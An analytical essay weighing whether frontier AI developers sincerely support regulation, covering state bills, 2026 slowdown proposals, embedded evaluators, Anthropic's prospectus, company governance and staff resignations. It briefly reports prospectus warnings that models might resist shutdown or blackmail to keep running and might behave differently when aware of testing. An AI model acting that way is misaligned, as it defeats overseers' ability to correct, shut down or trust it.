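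By 2025, California was considering SB 53, a milder transparency bill that the leading companies could comply with fairly cheaply. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have spared it from doing similar paperwork twice. Such paperwork may not be a good guide to how a company behaves. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another "for real".

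New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the fines could hurt smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that spent very large sums on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating a version much closer to California's law, with fines capped at $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

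Illinois went further than either state with SB 315, which requires an outside audit every year. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) notes that New York had required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in favour of SB 315. Legislators responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect trade secrets, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Protecting trade secrets lowers the commercial risk of an audit for the company, but it doesn't necessarily make the audit easier to pass.

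Legislators also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that it gave private citizens no right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, up to $3 million per violation. These changes helped every large developer, whoever asked for them. The House passed the bill by 110 votes to 0, so by then the companies can't have given up much by supporting it.

OpenAI supported SB 315 because matching state laws could become a national standard. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) says legislators were pursuing such a standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. They estimated that California, New York and Illinois made up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. For a company that sells in all three states, complying with similar laws is cheaper than complying with different ones. If OpenAI's main aim was to keep compliance simple, its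 support for SB 315 is consistent with its earlier opposition to SB 1047.

California's SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models. In early versions of the bill, a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some lawsuits, which a developer worried mainly about liability should have liked. In November 2026, Amodei rejected this kind of protection in federal law. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. If Congress followed his advice, Anthropic would have to meet the new rules and could still face lawsuits and stricter state laws.

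### Money for elections

In August 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political fund that began with commitments of more than $100 million. It campaigns for light national rules in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but his spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders badly wanted someone to restrain their rivals.

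Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards. Anthropic could easily afford the donation, which was about 0.025 per cent of what it raised from its share sale nine months later. But the donation put Anthropic in open opposition to a much richer fund and to a White House that disliked state regulation, which was a bigger risk than endorsing a bill that everybody was about to vote for.

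### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

Anthropic's proposals became much stricter in 2026. In June it published a plan for a federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would make frontier developers publish regular risk reports and hire independent evaluators. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* adds that under the plan the government could block risky models, and that a system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from seeking out lenient ones. In an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared politicians to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

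In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for developers to slow the rate at which their models improve. The essay links to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that democratic countries and their companies agree on standards and limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He said some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime, because passing laws takes time.

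Other leaders responded warmly. Altman said OpenAI would accept evaluators on the same terms. Musk was more guarded. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so his support doesn't seem to have slowed the company's releases.

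OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Later that month, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, it argued for national and international standards, with common measurements and incident reports. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI could surpass people in intelligence. The limits would loosen as safety techniques improved. OpenAI itself gave the race explanation when they argued that more careful developers need shared standards so that they don't lose ground to less careful ones.

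They think the best measure for such limits is perplexity, used alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is:

$$(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$$

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, while one-quarter would give a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The score depends on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so companies would need a common test. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its perplexity, so a limit based mainly on perplexity could miss the abilities people worry about most. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, despite their value to competitors, but it doesn't say which law would set the limits or who would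 enforce them.

On the same day, in the second part of his essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and rules to control the pace of frontier development as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* says the plan would let the government block unsafe models and was more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

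### What developers had carried out by December

Most of these plans were still only plans in early December 2026.

| Promise or proposal | State of progress |
|---|---|
| Employee-like access for evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR staff since October; other evaluators have less access |
| The same at OpenAI | Agreements with four assessors, on narrower terms |
| Outside auditors and internal safety teams under the White House Accord | Due by 31 December |
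| Board committees and minimum standards under the Accord | Due by 31 January 2027 |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Proposal only; Anthropic waits 14 days by choice |
| Limits on how intelligent AI may become | Proposal only |

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Six people from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, have office space and company hardware at Anthropic and can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined details, but METR can publicly disagree with a removal.

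These terms were apparently hard to get. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published. Anthropic's other evaluators have a weaker position. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chose its evaluators, which the assignment system in its June plan was meant to prevent.

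OpenAI's version falls further short. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the agreements the company signed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models work against their developers. Transluce has six weeks to check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower job than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its job looks more like contract work than oversight.

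Mowshowitz welcomes all this but says it isn't what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk to only some of the staff. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was the main point of Amodei's proposal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

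The White House Accord is weaker still. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the one-page document on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that they agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. President Trump called it self-policing, and the companies can leave at any time. They met officials on 3 December to set the dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even then, the commitment was only that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

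Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to any new model that advances the frontier, and safety research is exempt. If a company produced such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep it from using its best model to build the next one for 12 per cent of the time, and a 90-day wait would do so for 75 per cent. Anthropic accepts a short wait alone and asks for a much longer one if it applies to everybody, as the race explanation predicts. But a company would do the same if it wanted credit for supporting a strict rule it didn't expect to pass, and Trump had already rejected a slowdown.

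### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Some critics suspect that large developers want rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. In November, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that the rules would let incumbents shut out new competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. He also complained that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

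Suppose an annual audit costs $2 million. That is 20 per cent of revenue for a start-up that earns $10 million, 0.4 per cent for a company that earns $500 million and 0.004 per cent for one that earns $50 billion. Requiring audits of every developer would therefore be a serious barrier to start-ups. But SB 315 applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a cost of at most 0.4 per cent won't keep a serious competitor out. Jeremy Kudon, who represents a coalition of start-ups, told Illinois senators that the audits would hurt firms with few or no lawyers, but most such firms would never need an audit. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for companies that aren't at the frontier.

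Capture can also take the form of weak rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The method the experts mentioned most often, in 15 of the interviews, was agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions politicians consider. They worried mainly that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some aims over others. By this standard, the voluntary Accord looks much more like capture than a law that could block Anthropic's models does. SB 53 is in between, since it is binding but largely requires what the leading companies already did.

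A speed limit could protect the leader more subtly. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another. If a rule makes both work at half speed, the second will need six months to reach the point where the leader is now, so the leader can sell the best model for twice as long. A rule that stops everyone at the same level of capability would instead shrink the lead, because the leader gets there first and has to wait while the others catch up. Amodei's plan includes both kinds of rule, since companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before going further. OpenAI's proposal is mostly of the second kind.

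If Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, as Karpf says, it would benefit from a rule that kept developers in their current order. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after he announced the plan and a six-week delay to the company's next model, according to a Reuters report relayed by Michael Parekh's newsletter. This suggests investors didn't mind, though share prices move for many reasons.

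Fear of rivals also explains these facts. As in the example of two developers who care only about catastrophe, someone who thinks a joint slowdown is much safer would want a rule that lets every developer keep its place. The same company may have both motives. Economists call this "bootleggers and Baptists", because in the American South Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally.

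The two motives would lead to different choices over details that affect profit but have little effect on safety. A company seeking protection should want federal law to override stricter state laws, a shield from lawsuits, and rules that reach small competitors. In 2026 Anthropic opposed broad versions of the override and the shield, and asked for lighter treatment of smaller firms, so simple regulatory capture probably doesn't explain its position. The evidence against capture is weaker for OpenAI, which fought SB 1047. Its president funds opponents of state regulation, and its own proposals don't include a body to enforce them.

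### What remains of the charge of solutionism

The leading developers no longer neglect institutional measures. Anthropic has asked for a government with the power to block its products. It has also spent $20 million on elections, which a company that saw only technical answers wouldn't do. Both companies have given outsiders at least partial access.

But the institutions they propose would mostly serve technical work. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about alignment from models that weak. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wants a slowdown now because he thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. The proposed evaluators would mostly inspect models, training and safeguards. OpenAI would let developers pass its first threshold if people could still monitor the models.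 It restated its plan for an automated AI researcher in the same document where it called for international standards.

This position treats law as a way to give engineers time, rather than assuming that engineering is enough. That is reasonable if the danger is a model that escapes human control, but it does much less to settle who should own such a model or whether anyone should build it. Amodei says society must have a say in how people use AI. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, but they also call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI, which leaves society to decide only how far and how fast.

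## What prospectuses, court records and departing staff reveal

Altman and Amodei were writing for the public in their essays on slowing AI, and they would face little penalty if they turned out not to mean what they said. Misleading investors is riskier. Section 11 of America's Securities Act of 1933 lets people who buy newly issued shares sue over a false statement or an important omission in the registration document, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A lawsuit can also force people to hand over messages that they never expected a stranger to read. Employees who resign in protest sometimes give up shares, which makes their criticism stronger evidence of what they believe than most criticism is.

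These sources have their own biases. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, because omitting one could cost billions and adding one costs very little. Each side in a lawsuit publicises the messages that help its case. Newspapers report a resignation when the person leaving says something alarming, but rarely when someone leaves happily for a better job.

### What Anthropic told its investors

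Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it, turned it into a weapon or gave it a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to keep themselves running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

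Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. But SpaceX, which owns xAI, had the same legal duty when it listed in June, and risks fill only about 38 of the 277 pages in its filing (14 per cent), compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's (28 per cent). Anthropic may worry more about AI, or its lawyers may just be more cautious. SpaceX's percentage could also be lower because its filing has to describe a rocket business.

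Anthropic often presents a danger to the world as a danger to its business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning that models developing too fast for adequate safety measures could lead to accidents, regulation and a damaged reputation, and so "adversely affect our business". A risk factor is supposed to explain why the investment might lose money, so this wording isn't evidence that Anthropic cares only about money.

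Anthropic's admissions about its own methods are more useful. In a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September, the company wrote that its models' possible awareness of being tested was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. In January, Leike had attributed only a minor part of the improvement in Claude's scores to test-awareness. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since he was explaining one set of scores and the prospectus also has to cover later, more capable models. Still, his readers would have more confidence in the tests than Anthropic's investors would, and Anthropic had more to lose by overstating its confidence to investors. This is evidence against developers being sure their methods work, but they could still be betting on them.

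Anthropic gave investors no figure for its spending on safety. It called the work "resource-intensive", said the returns were unclear, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. According to Hindustan Times, the company had separately disclosed that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power that went to its AI research in a sample week in July. This isn't a full measure of effort, because some safety work needs people more than chips. But 6 per cent is still a small share for a company whose chief executive said, on the day of the listing, that "an obsession with safety" had been in its DNA from the start.

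The prospectus also warned investors that Anthropic's structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported. Many companies ask shareholders to accept lower profits now for higher ones later, but Anthropic's warning includes the long term, so shareholders might never recover some of the profit they forgo. The warning makes it harder for them to complain if Anthropic gives up a profitable product, but it doesn't oblige the company to do so.

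### The founders' letter and a sceptical reader

In a letter opening their pitch to investors, Anthropic's seven founders called the company "a deeply values-driven organization", founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. According to the Greek site Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, they asked future shareholders not to treat the shares as a simple investment. They also called their devotion to the mission a competitive advantage because it attracts talented staff. Anthropic listed drifting from the mission as a risk, which competition, departures and its own rapid growth could cause.

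Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds Anthropic's prospectus evasive. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible, and that it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

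Reporters found the same warnings startling because they compared them with other companies' prospectuses, whereas Mowshowitz compared them with what Anthropic says elsewhere. His comparison is the better test of whether talk of catastrophe is a sales pitch. Serazio argued that investors were the real audience for such talk. If so, Anthropic should have made the most of it in a document written to sell shares. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic toned the danger down instead, which is the opposite of what Serazio's argument would lead us to expect. This isn't decisive, because lawyers tone most things down.

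The prospectus also gives investors a narrower commitment on slowing down than Amodei has made. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but the rest of its plan for pacing AI depends on the whole industry taking part. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as safety required, without making that depend on other companies. A company could keep both promises by delaying any model it thought unsafe while refusing to slow its general progress unless its rivals did the same.

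Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He says the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't manage this. According to CBS News, it also warned them that models built this way could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might arrive too fast for anyone to check them. NPR reports that METR concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were already improving at about twice the previous rate, mostly because its researchers were using AI tools, and found no clear bottleneck that would slow this down.

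The race explanation predicts that a developer would fear a process and still feel unable to do without it. The developer might worry that a careless company will build the most powerful AI, or that a competitor will take its customers. The passage as Mowshowitz describes it is about losing business, so it supports the commercial explanation at least as well as the race explanation. However, a prospectus would naturally stress that kind of loss.

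### How much commercial pressure Anthropic is under

The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars, whereas Mowshowitz considers the company profitable. Anthropic reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72 billion came from accounting charges, mainly because the notes it had issued to raise money rose in value along with the company. It had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had about $131 billion at the end of June.

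A company with that much cash could survive a long delay to a new model, but Anthropic's contracts are a bigger difficulty. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and most of its cloud agreements can't be cancelled. One of them will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Over a six-month pause, Anthropic would owe about $18.6 billion on that contract alone. It could still get some value from the chips by serving existing customers or doing safety research. But having signed these contracts, it needs its sales to keep growing quickly, and it relies on new models for that growth.

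The supplier in that contract is SpaceX, which owns xAI, so Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to the owner of a rival that failed the 2026 AI Safety Index. A developer driven mainly by fear of careless competitors would hesitate to do that. Renting the chips does prevent xAI from training its own models on them, but SpaceX could use the rent to buy more.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

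Anthropic's stated purpose as a public benefit corporation is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake, not the wider public, can sue directors for failing to balance that purpose against profit.

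Control therefore depends mostly on who chooses the directors. Anthropic has five kinds of share, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes along these lines:

| Share | Main holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, among others | One vote each, 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| Class F | The seven founders, through a company called Founder LLC | One share with 50.1% on general matters |
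| Class T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than founders | Votes on limited matters |
| Class N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of them can decide a general shareholder vote even if every other investor disagrees.

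The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. NPR says it can appoint four of the seven directors, and that the founders effectively control the other three seats. Older accounts say three of five, the figure an Anthropic spokesperson gave in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in 2023, when the board had five seats. Either figure gives the trust a majority of one seat. Mowshowitz says one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the rest, and Kingston, a business ethics professor, answers "Kinda" when he asks whether the trust really elects a majority. If the trust couldn't rely on that seat, it and the founders would control three directors each.

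The trust can't dismiss Amodei itself. It would have to appoint directors willing to do so, and it could lose its power in the process. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. NPR reported that, after the share sale, dissolving the trust would instead require the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, so any one founder could block it.

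This structure protects safety well against impatient shareholders but much less against impatient founders. If investors wanted to release a model and the founders wanted to test it for another three months, the investors would lose, because they can't outvote either the founders or the trust's directors. If the founders wanted to release it and the trust wanted to wait, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three, but Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee".

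The founders also have a lot of money at stake. The Straits Times reports that the company's leaders have pledged to give 80 per cent of their shares to charity, which would reduce a $20 billion stake to $4 billion. That is a large sacrifice if they go through with it, but $4 billion is still a fortune, and a founder with ambitious plans for giving away the other $16 billion also has a reason to care about the share price.

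The founders' special share will expire over time and, once enough of them have left, the trust will effectively run the company. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports one recent appointment. An outsider with a scientific background may ask good questions about a dangerous model, but trustees choose directors, so they have only indirect influence over whether the model is released.

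### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's non-profit board could dismiss its chief executive directly, but when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and staff who held valuable shares campaigned successfully for his return. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors and customers that week that this couldn't happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could. The trust reassures investors because it won't suddenly remove the management, but this also makes it a weaker check.

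In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and ended the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 per cent and kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, didn't block the change but obtained conditions. Directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

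Removing the cap fits the commercial explanation, since it made OpenAI's shares easier to sell. The conditions complicate that explanation, because they bind OpenAI more firmly than the trust binds Anthropic. OpenAI would have to go back to two elected officials to change them. It might well do so, and a critic interviewed by Fortune said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if its structure got in the way of a share sale. The same people also fill most of the seats on both of OpenAI's boards, so if the foundation overruled the company, its directors would largely be overruling themselves.

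In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when a developer's mission and commercial interests conflict. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, that power formally belongs to a body with no duty to make money. OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that such a body also needs the staff's support.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

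Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming they had betrayed a charity by turning it into a business. In May 2026 a jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding. The verdict doesn't settle whether he was right about the charity, but the dispute had already made years of private messages public.

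One of the most revealing documents is an email Altman sent to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that a non-profit could hold the technology for the world while the people who built it earned what they might at a successful start-up. He added that they would "aggressively support" all regulation.

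Altman was making the race argument in private before he had a product to sell, so he didn't invent it to protect one. However, he was trying to recruit Musk, who was known to fear Google's work on AI, so even this email was a kind of pitch. The line about regulation is less convincing now, given OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047.

Other messages show how public and private reasons could differ. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, because an unscrupulous person might use its work to build something unsafe. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI's founders therefore already expected its public commitment to openness to end. Sutskever's reason for ending it was safety, so the difference between what OpenAI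 said publicly and privately isn't simply evidence of greed.

By 2017 the founders realised they would need far more money than donors were likely to give, and they argued over who would control a for-profit company. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could let him become a dictator through AGI, even though they had set up OpenAI partly to stop Demis Hassabis from becoming one. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation, and how it connected to his political goals. They had worked with him for nearly two years and still weren't sure, so outsiders ought to be cautious about guessing.

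Brockman kept a diary, which is probably closer to his real thoughts than anything he wrote to persuade somebody. In 2017 he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. He also worried that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they became a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI has complained that Musk's lawyers took such entries out of context, and a diary records passing moods as well as settled aims. Still, the entries show that at least one founder was thinking about personal wealth, and worrying about honesty, well before OpenAI had a product that could make him rich.

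Musk's messages were also concerned with competition. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote that OpenAI had zero chance of mattering beside Google unless it changed dramatically, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He now owns a competitor, so he had a commercial reason to bring the case as well as a grievance.

This evidence makes the race explanation more believable for OpenAI's early years and shows the commercial explanation becoming stronger as costs grew. It gives less support to the belief explanation, because the founders' best-known messages are about talent, money and control, and contain little about how to make an AI system safe. The founders feared most that the wrong person would own AGI. Alignment doesn't solve that problem, because a perfectly aligned system would obey a dictator too. The founders planned to solve it by building AGI first,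 but then disagreed about which of them might become a dictator.

### What people said when they resigned

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that the company put products ahead of safety and wrote that it needed a "cultural change" to develop advanced AI safely. Altman accepted that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so he evidently still believed in technical safety research at a frontier developer and had lost faith only in OpenAI. This supports the belief explanation in his case, though his complaint supports the commercial explanation for OpenAI.

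Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI a month earlier, thought he would lose more. OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI said it would not take anybody's shares, and he kept his. He couldn't have known that would happen when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant it when he said he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. Because of the agreements, the silence of people who left OpenAI before the Vox report is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

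Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He said he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society. His letter fits the idea that commercial and competitive pressure wears down sincere people, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of any specific wrong or give examples that would let anyone check that idea.

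Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned more bluntly that the people building AI think it could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested, so he had not worked there long enough to own them. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so leaving then was expensive. Because he gave up the money, it is hard to see his warning as an attempt to raise the share price. His decision shows that he was sincere, but he could still be mistaken about what his colleagues think.

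### How far the people who leave are typical

A few resignations can't show what a company of about 5,300 people thinks. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 employees think their employer is reckless, and that 10 per cent of them resign publicly in a given year, compared with 1 per cent of everybody else. For every 1,000 employees, 5 critics and 9 or 10 others would resign publicly. The critics, who make up 5 per cent of staff, would account for about a third of the public resignations and a larger share of the press coverage.

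People who stay aren't a neutral sample either. NPR reports that Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each. If that total includes the founders, the others still average up to $17 million. Staff who aren't founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading. Being able to sell makes it easier to leave rich, but anyone with unvested shares has a strong financial reason to stay, and to think well of the company, until they vest. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, expects the money to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

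The two groups mostly agree about the danger, though. Amodei and Leike both acknowledge it, and staff who remain at AI companies have signed an open letter asking for frontier development to be paced, so Coxon's claim that his former colleagues are frightened is fairly easy to believe. They disagree with him about whether working at a frontier developer reduces the danger, and people who think it does are more likely to stay.
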